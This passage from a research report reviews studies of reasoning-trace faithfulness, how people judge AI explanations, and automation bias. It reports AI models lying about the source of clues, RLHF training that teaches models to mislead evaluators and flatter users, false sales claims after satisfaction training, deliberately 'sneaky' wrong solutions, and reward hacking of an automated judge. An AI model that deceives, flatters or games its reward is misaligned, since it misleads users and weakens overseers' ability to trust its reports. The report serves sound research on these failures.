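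Models trained on iGSM usually compute only the quantities that the question requires, which looks like planning. In the original problems, the question always asks for the last quantity in the chain. When the question asked about an earlier quantity instead, the model sometimes continued toward the old target. In the manatee problem, for example, it might be asked for the salivary glands and go on to compute the organs too, while still ignoring the walruses. The effect was small. At 20 operations, the share of correct solutions with such unnecessary steps rose from 0.4 to 3.7 percent. The result was clearer when a model was trained on traces that computed everything in the problem. That model wrote a minimal trace for only 40 percent of 15-operation problems, compared with 99.9 percent for the ordinary model. The ordinary model therefore learned to leave out unnecessary steps largely from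 its training examples.

These models had 124 million parameters, about the size of GPT-2 from 2019, and were trained only on artificial arithmetic. Large models learn from varied text, can notice their own mistakes and may use their traces differently. The experiments also don't measure faithfulness, since a model that writes m = A + w may really have added those two numbers.

### The case that traces are informative

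People who defend the use of traces argue that strict faithfulness is the wrong standard. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) compares a trace to a scratchpad, which a model uses when it can't solve a problem without writing out the steps. On this view, it matters little that a model fails to mention a hint it can use without written reasoning. Planning sabotage or deceiving its trainers would take many steps, and a model that needs to write those steps down will leave evidence of them.

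METR tested this by making the hints harder. The researchers chose mathematics problems that a model got wrong in ten out of ten attempts, then added a hint to the answer. Simple hints stated the answer outright. A harder one gave it as the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002 (54 + 4,002 = 4,056). For each hint, the researchers measured how likely the model was to work it out without any written reasoning. Because the problems were too hard for the model to solve and the answers too hard to guess, a right answer meant the model had used the hint.

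METR then searched reasoning traces from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3-235B for any that neither acknowledged the clue nor showed the main steps of working it out. It found three among 21,272 runs in which the model needed written reasoning to understand the clue, and even those may have been labeling errors. The same models often failed the stricter standard of admitting that they had used a clue. In one of METR's examples, the clue is "7 + 8 × 2" and the model writes that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2 and adding 7. The model has lied about the source, but a reader can see exactly how it got 23. Even with simple clues, which the models often failed to acknowledge, an automated detector caught 99 percent of the cases.

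This is strong evidence that models of that generation rarely hid reasoning they needed to write down. It also fits the results of Jia and Mu and of Boppana and colleagues, in which traces were more closely related to the answer on harder questions. But METR used an unnatural prompt to make the models rely on the clues, which may also have made them mention the clues more. METR also kept only clues that a model could solve at least 95 percent of the time with written reasoning. This is sensible for a study of concealment, but it means the reasoning was nearly always within the model's ability, so the study can't show what traces look like when the model is struggling.

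### Why a necessary trace can still be invalid

When a task takes more computation than a model can do for a single token, the model needs to write down intermediate results. This makes the work hard to leave out of the text, but the work can still be wrong. Later steps need a number to continue from, and in the manatee problem they continue equally well whether 21 came from the glands or from the manatees.

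In the iGSM results, the model trained without traces correctly answered every problem of up to four operations, so these problems did not require a trace. The ordinary model's traces for them were valid anyway. At 23 operations, the model without traces scored 17.7 percent, close to the score for always answering zero, while the ordinary model scored 58 percent. The written steps helped the ordinary model at this length, but almost a third of its correct answers had invalid traces. Problems that require a trace are long and unfamiliar, which also makes mistakes more likely.

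When a model has relied on a bad step in its written reasoning, a reader can find the step by checking the reasoning against the problem. Evidence that the model used its written reasoning doesn't make this check unnecessary, because the reasoning it used may be wrong.

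## How well human readers judge machine reasoning

Checking each step of a trace against the problem is slow, and most readers will have formed an impression of the text before they start. Part of that impression comes from how easy the text feels to read, which psychologists call processing fluency. This report has so far used "fluency" for a quality of the text rather than the reader's experience of it. The two usually occur together, because grammatical, well-organized prose takes less effort to read.

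### Does easy reading make a claim seem true?

Ease of reading can be a sensible clue to truth. A fact has one true version and many possible false ones, so people probably see the true version more often, and familiar statements are easier to read. The clue misleads when a statement is easy to read for reasons unrelated to its truth.

Psychologists have studied this mostly through repetition. In a typical experiment, people read a list of obscure claims, then rate the truth of a second list that mixes some of those claims with new ones. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 such studies, covering 31,184 participants. After a correction for signs that weak results had gone unpublished, repeated claims scored 0.37 standard deviations higher than new ones. If ratings follow a bell curve, a repeated claim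 would be rated above a new one about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if repetition had no effect. Earlier studies found that the effect persists when people know the relevant facts or have an incentive to be accurate.

But repetition may also strengthen the links in memory between the things a claim mentions, which could make the claim seem truer even if it is no easier to process. Changing only how a statement looks is a cleaner test of the effect of ease. Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, showed 229 students statements about which country a city is in, some in colors that stood out against the white screen and some in paler ones. The students judged the more visible statements true more often, but the effect was only about 0.13 standard deviations. Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual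 fluency on truth judgments*, found no effect of color contrast in two online studies, although people read the high-contrast statements faster. Wording may matter too. The review *Designing persuasive health materials using processing fluency* lists an experiment in which people judged rhyming sayings more accurate than unrhymed ones.

Replications have not supported the idea that hard-to-read text makes people think harder. *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, 2015) reexamined a famous experiment in which people solved an average of 2.45 out of three trick problems in a hard-to-read font and 1.90 in a normal one. The benefit disappeared in the pooled data from that experiment and 16 attempts to replicate it. A related experiment had reported that such fonts improve logical reasoning by 0.64 standard deviations, but a later attempt found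 a difference of −0.03, according to *Overcoming intuition*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications. Printing a model's answers in a hard-to-read font would therefore probably not make people check them more carefully.

These experiments used short statements and puzzles, not arguments written by a machine. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) comes closer to testing such arguments. Its 81 participants rated fluent but false AI text 6.28 on average and true text 5.78, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.43). They failed to tell the two apart, but the comparison doesn't show that fluency was the reason, and a sample this small could miss a modest real difference.

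### Which sentence did the model depend on?

To explain how a model reached its answer, a reader has to know which sentences in the trace influenced later ones. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell. They collected traces from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 on 15 school-level math problems, all of which the models solved. They then deleted one sentence from a trace, left the rest in place and had the model write a chosen later sentence again. By their definition, a target sentence depends on an earlier sentence s if

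> M(problem, all sentences before the target) ≉ M(problem, the same sentences without s)

where M gives the sentence the model writes next and ≉ means "differs in meaning from". They excluded the sentence immediately before the target, because without it the model would simply write that sentence again. The models always took the most probable token, so random sampling could not cause a difference. Another language model rated the similarity of the old and new sentences out of 10. The researchers counted a score of 2 or less as a change and 8 or more as no change, and left out the cases in between.

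They then gave 50 multiple-choice questions to 80 people, all native English speakers with at least a bachelor's degree. Each question showed a problem and a trace up to the target sentence, with four earlier sentences marked. Participants had to pick the marked sentence whose removal would change the target. As a hint, they saw how the replacement sentence would begin.

One question concerned James, who runs three 60-meter sprints three times a week. The target was "Each sprint is 60 meters." The four options, in paraphrase, were:

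- **A:** James is doing sprints.
- **B:** The problem gives three sprints, three times a week, at 60 meters each.
- **C:** The model will break the problem down step by step.
- **D:** The first thing to do is understand the components.

The correct answer is C, although B looks obvious because only it mentions the 60 meters. The model still wrote a sentence with the same meaning as the target when B was removed, but without C it began a sentence about what it should find first.

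Participants answered 29.0 percent of the questions correctly on average, compared with 25 percent for guessing. The best scored 48 percent and the worst 12 percent. People with a scientific or technical background, more education, or more frequent AI use did no better than others. On half of the questions, at least half of the participants chose the same option, but that option was right only 40 percent of the time.

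Accuracy was 37.8 percent on DeepSeek-R1's traces and 20.9 percent on Qwen-3's. The Qwen-3 figure is below chance, so participants were probably not just guessing on those questions. They seem to have shared a mistaken idea of what mattered.

### Is deletion a fair test?

Deleting a sentence shows whether the model could do without it, but not whether the model used it. The sprint problem also states the 60 meters, so the model could find the number there when B was missing, though it may have taken it from B when B was present. Likewise, deleting the sentence in the orchard answer that gives 200 surviving trees might change nothing, because the model could subtract 40 from 240 again.

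The test also counts changes that hardly matter to the solution. In one trace, DeepSeek-R1 worked out the price of 16 glasses and then wrote "Wait, is that right?" This sentence depended on the trace's opening words, "Okay, let's see." Without them, the model stated the total instead of questioning it. Most participants who agreed on an answer had picked a line of arithmetic. The opening words may have had this effect only because the model was almost equally likely to question the total or state it, so a trivial edit was enough to change the outcome. This can happen even when the model always takes the most probable token.

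The problems were also easy, and the experiments with corrupted steps showed that a small model relied much less on its written steps when it could work out the answer from the question. On harder problems, the sentences that contain the calculation might matter more, and readers might find them more easily.

Participants knew exactly what counted as dependence, had a hint, and needed to find only one influential sentence, so Levy and colleagues have good evidence that people are bad at predicting how a model would respond to an edited trace. This is a problem for anyone who reads a trace to explain a model's behavior, but less of a problem for someone looking for mistakes, who can see that 240 should be 200 without knowing which sentence led the model to write 240.

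### Finding planted errors

People do much better when they only have to check whether the reasoning is right. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), 125 undergraduates checked four- to seven-step solutions to school-level word problems. Each student saw one correct solution and nine that each contained a different kind of planted error, such as a miscalculation or a missing step. Students who read ordinary step-by-step text judged 73.5 percent of the solutions correctly and identified the wrong step 66.1 percent of the time.

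The readers were university students checking arithmetic meant for children, with no time limit. Nine of the ten solutions were wrong, so a student who rejected everything would have scored 90 percent. The 73.5 percent figure implies that the students accepted between 18 and 29 percent of the faulty solutions, depending on how they judged the correct one. In ordinary use, most solutions are right, so readers have less reason to be suspicious and would probably miss more of the errors.

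In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested 800 crowd workers on a less clear-cut task. Each worker saw a picture and short description of a situation, and a model's explanation of why the behavior was or wasn't morally acceptable. The researchers left some explanations intact and planted one kind of error in each of the others: an omission of a necessary step, a contradiction within the explanation, or a hallucinated detail that was not in the picture or description. The workers said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

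| Explanation | Workers who reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Hallucination | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Omissions are probably harder to spot because the reader has to notice something that isn't on the page. Some workers may also have thought the missing step was too obvious to state, in which case they did not really miss an error. When Park and colleagues examined explanations from six models without planting any errors, omissions were the most common fault.

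When few explanations are faulty, most of the ones a reader flags can be false alarms. Suppose 10 out of 100 explanations lack a necessary step and the other 90 are sound. At the rates in the table, a reader would flag about 18 explanations, only 4 of them faulty, and would miss the other 6 faulty ones.

Workers who missed a planted error gave average ratings of 4.08 for agreement and 3.12 for trust, close to the ratings for sound explanations. Those who noticed it gave 3.30 and 1.99. Noticing an error may lower trust, but people who already agree with a verdict may also look less closely at the reasoning, and the study can't separate these two explanations. The problem is probably worse for moral questions than for arithmetic, because readers often have an opinion about the verdict and no way to check it.

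### Confidence, length and polish

Park and colleagues also varied the explanations' tone by adding words such as "perhaps" or "definitely". Workers reported errors in 50.4 percent of hedged explanations, 47.0 percent of neutral ones and 40.5 percent of confident ones. These averages are too low to cover only faulty explanations, so they must include sound ones, and part of the drop could come from fewer false alarms. But the effect was largest for omissions, which readers already found hardest to detect. Workers checked confident explanations less well, even though tone made almost no difference to agreement or to their reported trust in the model.

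*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) found that people overestimated the accuracy of models' answers when they read the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, people judged the answers' accuracy better and got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Expressions of doubt therefore help readers if the model uses them in the right places, but an error that the model makes with near certainty would still be worded confidently.

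Rewriting can make a text more convincing without adding any evidence. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), AI models rewrote texts about artificial sweeteners in a chain, each working from the previous version. Readers found the final versions more credible than the originals, whether the original was cautious or assertive. They also rated the level of confidence as more appropriate, with the average rising from 3.72 to 4.74 for the cautious text and from 3.65 to 4.41 for the assertive one. However, the more credible versions did not make readers more willing to use sweeteners.

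People also have good reason to like AI-polished prose, because clear writing is useful. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), readers rated AI-edited research abstracts the clearest. When they knew who had written what, 55 percent selected the edited versions, compared with 27 to 28 percent for the purely human and purely AI-written ones. These readers weren't checking the research for errors. Such a preference becomes risky when someone treats it as a judgment of correctness, for example in ratings that developers use to train models.

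The style of an explanation doesn't always affect how well people judge it. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared four explanation conditions and found no evidence that they substantially changed how well people's confidence matched their accuracy. The set of cases people judged made more difference. Readers may also learn to resist a familiar style. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) found that models wrote longer messages and hedged less than human persuaders, but became less persuasive during the experiment, while the humans did not.

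### Expertise, time and access to the problem

Experts can be swayed by readability too, at least when they edit. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2026) asked people with relevant expertise to edit research abstracts for submission to a hypothetical conference. When the editors didn't know where an abstract came from, they changed AI-written ones less than human-written ones, often because the AI text seemed more readable. Editors with a PhD revised the AI text more extensively than other editors did. Expert reviewers' decisions on abstracts edited this way did not depend on whether a human or an AI had written the original. But accepting an abstract is mostly a judgment of writing, so an expert who accepts a readable one has not necessarily overlooked a bad argument.

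There is less evidence on how well experts judge substance. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the researchers who rejected the AI agents' papers had already worked on the same questions. The annotators who reviewed physics solutions for Yeadon and colleagues often disagreed about where an error was. Neither study gave laypeople the same material, so it is hard to say how much expertise helped.

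People who spent more time on a question did not reliably judge it better in these experiments. Levy and colleagues found no relationship between the time people spent on a question, 52 seconds on average, and whether they got it right. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), where people judged whether claims were true, the correlation between time and accuracy was only 0.099. But participants decided how long to spend, and people tend to spend longer on questions they find difficult, which could hide a real benefit of taking more time. We can also learn little about what a specialist could find in a day from judgments made in about a minute.

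How the reasoning is displayed alongside the problem may matter more. Zhou and colleagues tested three interactive formats that put the problem beside the solution, summarized the given quantities and gave each quantity a consistent color. The best format drew the solution as a graph, with arrows from each number to the results calculated from it. Students using the graph judged 85.6 percent of solutions correctly and identified the wrong step 85.2 percent of the time. They spent an average of 58 seconds per solution, compared with 65 for plain text. A graph of the faulty orchard answer would have no arrow from the 200 surviving trees to the harvest.

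Students who read plain text could also see the problem, so access to it doesn't by itself explain the improvement, and the interactive formats changed several things at once. The paper also reports identical test statistics for accuracy, error location and time, which is almost certainly a mistake, so its significance levels are doubtful. The 19-point gap in finding the wrong step is large enough to justify repeating the experiment with mostly correct solutions.

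Outside evidence can make people more confident in their mistakes. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, people given retrieved passages were more confident than people given only a model's explanation, whether they were right or wrong. In both groups, average confidence in wrong judgments was above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1.

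## Whether training on human approval makes errors more convincing

Developers also train models on people's judgments of models' answers. If readers sometimes approve a wrong answer because it sounds right, training on their approval could make such answers more common.

### From comparisons to a reward

Next-token training produces a model that continues text, and developers then train it further to make it a useful assistant. One of the most common methods is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three steps:

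1. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. Developers collect thousands of these choices.
2. Developers train a reward model, a separate network that gives each answer a score, to predict the choices.
3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training program makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty limits how far the model can drift from its starting point.

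In the widely used Bradley–Terry model, the scores r predict people's choices as follows:

> P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Suppose raters compare a hesitant, correct answer to the orchard problem (6,000) with a confident, wrong one (7,200), and 70 percent of them pick the wrong one. A reward model that predicts the raters perfectly will then score the wrong answer 0.85 higher than the correct one.

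### What a partly informed rater rewards

Imagine a rater who properly checks a share v of all answers, approving the right ones and rejecting the wrong ones. The rater approves unchecked answers with probability s, which depends only on how persuasive they are. If the model is right with probability c, then

> average approval = v × c + (1 − v) × s

Suppose a rater checks one answer in five, approving it only if it is right, and approves half of the answers they don't check. If the model is right 60 percent of the time, the rater approves 52 percent of its answers. Making the model right 10 points more often would add 2 points of approval, while making it persuasive enough that the rater approves 60 percent of unchecked answers would add 8.

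If the problems are at the limit of the model's ability, training may be unable to raise c. Raising s to 0.9 would still lift approval to 84 percent. The model would be right as often as before, but the rater would approve 72 percent of its wrong answers, up from 40 percent.

Training would not reward persuasion if v = 1 or correctness if v = 0. Most real training falls between these extremes, so a model that can find right answers should also become more accurate.

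Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a more general result. They study sycophancy, here meaning agreement with a user's mistaken belief, but their formula applies to any trait g that an answer can have. For light training of strength β,

> change in the average of g ≈ β × Cov(g, r)

where the covariance is taken over the answers that the original model gives. Training therefore makes a trait more common if answers with that trait tend to score higher. If the original model almost never gives such answers, training has little to amplify.

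The researchers also checked how often real reward models score agreement with a user's mistake above a correction. For factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, they generated 64 responses that agreed and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts. When the researchers sampled several answers and kept the one with the highest score, agreement with the wrong answer rose on these prompts and fell on the others, so the same procedure can make a model more truthful when the reward model scores corrections higher.

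### An experiment with human evaluators

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether training a model on human approval makes it mislead real people. The paper appeared at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, in 2025.

In the reading task, a model with 7 billion parameters chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for its choice. The researchers trained it with two reward models, one fitted to people's judgments of such arguments and the other to the general preferences of chatbot users.

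In the programming task, another 7-billion-parameter model wrote Python programs. A program counted as correct if it passed all the benchmark's tests (34 on average). But the training reward required passing only the two easiest, because a pilot had shown that people usually checked programs with two or three simple tests.

The researchers then had people judge 250 outputs from before training and 250 from after it, without saying which were which. For the reading task, 35 experienced readers had 3 minutes per answer and could consult the passage, which averaged about 5,000 tokens. For the programming task, 10 students who knew Python had 10 minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

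| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Judgments that were wrong, before → after | Wrong outputs approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved. With the task-specific reward, the readers ended up doing worse than if they had tossed a coin.

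The paper's headline figures are increases in false positives of 24.1 percentage points on reading questions and 18.3 points on programming. They cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Out of every 100 such answers in the reading task, people approved 41 before training and 65 after it. The figures don't measure changes in the model's error rate or in how often people misjudged its answers overall.

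Training removed some of the signs that had revealed the reading model's errors. Before training, its arguments sometimes began by supporting one answer and ended by supporting the other, which evaluators noticed. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and evaluators found its invented evidence more believable.

The programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so the students relied more on their own tests, and wrong programs often passed all of them. One such program passed 26.8 percent of the benchmark's tests, while the original model's more readable program for the same problem passed 58.3 percent.

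In a control experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for true correctness instead. Accuracy improved, and the false positive rate rose much less. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

### What the reward model could not see

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, examines the study's code and finds serious faults in the reading task. The reward models received the question, the two options and the model's argument, but not the passage. They therefore had almost no way to tell whether an answer was right, so v in the formula above was close to zero.

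The model in training didn't have enough information either. The code cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare the shortened stories with the full ones, and it classified 88.6 percent of the training examples and 86.4 percent of the validation examples as no longer containing enough information to determine the answer. In their reruns of the original setup, each trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98 percent of the time.

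They then repeated the experiment with the general reward, but gave both the model and the reward model the full story. This required a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B, that could handle longer text. They also had the model reason before answering, and marked for the reward model which quotations really came from the story. Accuracy rose above 70 percent, compared with about 50 percent in the original setup, which is no better than guessing. Increases in reward no longer reduced accuracy.

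The missing text doesn't fully explain the original result, though. With the new model and prompts, shortening the stories again brought accuracy back to near chance, but accuracy still didn't decline as the reward rose. So the newer model or the new prompts must have made some difference, and the original result seems to depend on details of the setup.

Chandna and colleagues showed that the corrected model was right more often, but they did not rerun the human study to test whether people were better at spotting its remaining errors. A model can become more accurate and still be more convincing when it is wrong. They also did not retrain the programming model, but they found that the code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. They would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming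 result.

The original authors replied that the flaws in the reward models were a deliberate part of the design. A reward model without the passage was meant to represent a person with no time to check a long text, and they said that many training systems also shorten their inputs. They had not told the models to deceive anyone or rewarded deception directly, so they still regard the misleading behavior as unintended. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper never presents the missing information as a choice. (An appendix does list what the reward models received, and the passage isn't on the list.)

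The human results are still some evidence, because the evaluators had the passage and approved more wrong answers. But the reading task shows what happens when the reward hardly depends on correctness, which most developers would try to avoid. The programming result is better evidence about ordinary training, because a few easy tests are a realistic way to check code. But it comes from only ten evaluators, and the rise in their error rate was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

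Neither side disputes that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. Chandna and colleagues say this has already happened in commercial systems that learn from user feedback, which differs from paid annotators' ratings.

### Feedback from users

The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released in ChatGPT in April 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. Among other changes, the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy.

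Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because its scores on standard tests looked good and users in a small trial liked it. User approval was part of both the training reward and the evidence for release, so the trial was unlikely to reveal that the model pleased people too much. The case concerns agreeableness rather than faulty reasoning, and OpenAI did not isolate the effect of the user ratings.

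In a more controlled experiment, *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested small Llama models as assistants in a simulated shop. The customer wanted a product with a certain feature, and the assistant had private information about the cheapest option. When that information didn't cover the feature, Llama-3-8B claimed the product had it in 20.9 percent of cases before training for user satisfaction and 84.5 percent afterward. When the information showed the product lacked the feature, the false claims rose from 11.8 to 67.9 percent.

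The researchers also estimated the models' beliefs from the probabilities they gave to multiple-choice answers. These estimates suggested that after the training the models could still tell true from false, but their claims depended less on what they believed. The assistant's confident recommendation would mislead a customer whether the assistant had misjudged the facts or misreported them.

Such behavior also occurs in current products, though rarely in its severe form. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) used automated classifiers to analyze 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, from one week in December 2025. About 1 in 1,300 had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. The most common cause was agreeing with what the user already believed, followed by giving precise answers to questions nobody could answer precisely. Users tended to rate conversations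 with this potential favorably, so training directly on their ratings could make the problem worse. The study doesn't show that such training caused the behavior it found.

### Training for solutions that people can check

Rewarding only correct answers avoids the incentive to please people, but it can make solutions hard to read. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school-level math problems, rewarding it only for correct final answers. The model became much more accurate, but it began to solve each problem in several ways, and its later solutions were largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds per solution judged these less accurately than the original model's solutions, and took longer to do so.

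The researchers therefore tried to train for correctness and checkability together. Their method uses a small model, the verifier, which predicts whether a solution is correct, and a larger one, the prover, which writes solutions in two roles. In its helpful role, the prover earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepts. In its sneaky role, it earns a reward for wrong solutions that the verifier accepts. After each round, the researchers train a new verifier on a mixture that includes the latest solutions of both kinds. Training on the sneaky solutions teaches the verifier to catch errors it has been missing, so persuasive wording alone should earn the prover less reward over time.

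Without such updates, a model can learn to exploit an automated judge as it might a human one. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model trained for a long time on an evaluator's verdicts kept earning more reward while its accuracy collapsed. Its reasoning became formulaic and lost its connection to the task. Giving the evaluator the correct answers to 1 percent of the prompts prevented the collapse.

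Kirchner and colleagues' method worked on both people and the verifier. Over successive rounds, people judged the helpful solutions more accurately and more quickly. By the end, these solutions were as easy to check as the original model's and were right much more often. People also got worse at spotting the errors in sneaky solutions, although this comes from a pilot with design flaws. The training therefore also produces a model that is good at writing convincing mistakes, which could be useful for training people or programs to find them.

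Training for checkability lowered accuracy, an effect the researchers call a legibility tax. The helpful prover reached about 60 percent accuracy, compared with 80 percent for the model trained only on correctness. The method worked only when the verifier was suitably smaller than the prover. With a verifier of the same size, the solutions were accurate but hard to check, and with one 10,000 times smaller, training became unstable. The method also requires problems with known answers, and its reward for correctness depends on the final answer, not the steps, as in the training recipes described earlier.

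In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) try to avoid the legibility tax by training one model, the solver, only to get right answers and a second to rewrite its solutions in a form that a verifier can check. On school-level problems, the solver was right 57.0 percent of the time and the rewritten solutions were right 56.9 percent of the time. Their version of the original method reached 22.3 percent.

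The paper didn't test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check. The method also makes the solutions somewhat less faithful to the solver's reasoning, because the second model writes a derivation for an answer the solver has already chosen. A reader could use the derivation to check the answer, but not to learn how the solver found it.

Ordinary reward models seem to do little to encourage checkable reasoning. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) compared three reward models' scores with a measure of how useful a reasoning trace is to a weaker model. The correlation was close to zero on problems that all 12 trace-writing models had solved.

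Training on human examples may help where training on human ratings doesn't. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model both for being correct and for producing output that a second network could not distinguish from human work. The model fixed bugs as successfully as models trained on correctness alone, while changing less of the original code. Smaller changes should be easier to review, but the experiment didn't measure how well people checked them.

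## How people come to rely on wrong machine advice

In most of the experiments above, people only had to judge a text. Someone using a model at work usually has to make a decision, and the model's answer is one of several things they could base it on. They can then show automation bias, which means relying too much on automated output. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of advice from hiring software, quotes a formal definition that distinguishes two kinds of resulting error. A commission error is following wrong advice, as when a farmer orders crates for 7,200 kilograms of fruit because a model gave that figure, even though the fallen trees are in plain view. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine didn't flag it, as when a programmer overlooks a bug that an AI reviewer didn't report.

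### Experiments before chatbots

Early research on these errors came from aviation, where the advice was a short message on a screen. In *Automation*, a report for NASA from the late 1990s, the psychologist Linda Skitka describes an experiment in which 80 students operated a simple flight simulator. They kept a symbol on a moving target and pressed buttons whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their craft passed a marked point on a map. Half of them had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers told these students that the aid sometimes made mistakes, but that the gauges and map never did. Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for another six.

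Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. They also followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct readings were on the same screen. Yet they did better overall, responding correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events compared with 83.7, because the aid helped them with the other 88.

On average, these students underestimated the aid, guessing that it had announced 81 percent of events when it had announced 94 percent. They made more errors if they felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges.

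Professional pilots made similar errors. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which a warning system falsely reported an engine fire. Before the flights, the researchers reminded the pilots that they could check five other signs of fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine anyway, though they later said on a questionnaire that the warning message alone would not justify doing so.

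Later research in medicine found similar effects. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, screened 13,821 papers from several fields and reviewed the 74 that met their criteria. Wrong advice from clinical decision-support software raised the relative risk of a wrong decision by 26 percent, so doctors who would otherwise get 30 cases in 100 wrong would get about 38 wrong. Most of the research still found that such software improved performance overall.

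A second review, Lyell and Coiera's *Automation bias and verification complexity* (2017), is more relevant to reasoning traces. It found automation bias in people who had only one task, typically a diagnosis in which the advice was laborious to check. Earlier researchers had mostly blamed the strain of multitasking. Few of the reviewed studies had tested the bias against a control group, so its usual size was uncertain.

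### Doctors with a chatbot

A 2025 trial in Pakistan tested whether training protects doctors from a chatbot's bad advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ordinary references and suggestions from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). Half of the physicians received the suggestions unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the suggestions for three of the cases.

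| | Sound suggestions | Suggestions with errors in three cases |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Correct top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After statistical adjustment, the differences were 14.0 and 18.3 percentage points. Both figures are averages that include the three cases in which both groups had sound suggestions. If the groups did equally well on those, the gap in reasoning scores on the other three was about 28 points. The averages also include physicians who never looked at the advice. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70 percent of each group consulted ChatGPT.

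But every physician in the trial had access to ChatGPT, so the trial can't show how much worse they did with flawed suggestions than they would have done without it. Part of the gap could come from help that the second group didn't get. The result does show that 20 hours of training didn't enable these physicians to filter out the errors.

A suggested category alone can lead radiologists into error. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. The researchers made up a suggested category for each mammogram, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent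 when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent.

### Fewer people say "I don't know"

Advice can also change whether people answer at all. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 participants in total. Each participant received six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the turtle in an animated version of *Momo*, and could decline to answer any of them. Some participants had access to advice from a model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers chose questions that this model almost always got wrong.

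In the first four experiments, participants saw the advice only if they asked for it, while in the last it appeared automatically. In three of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, while declining to answer cost nothing.

| Experiment | Paid for accuracy | Declined to answer, without AI → with AI | Correct, without AI → with AI |
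|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% → 6% | – |
| 1b | No | 44% → 3% | – |
| 2 | No | 17% → 1% | 28% → 10% |
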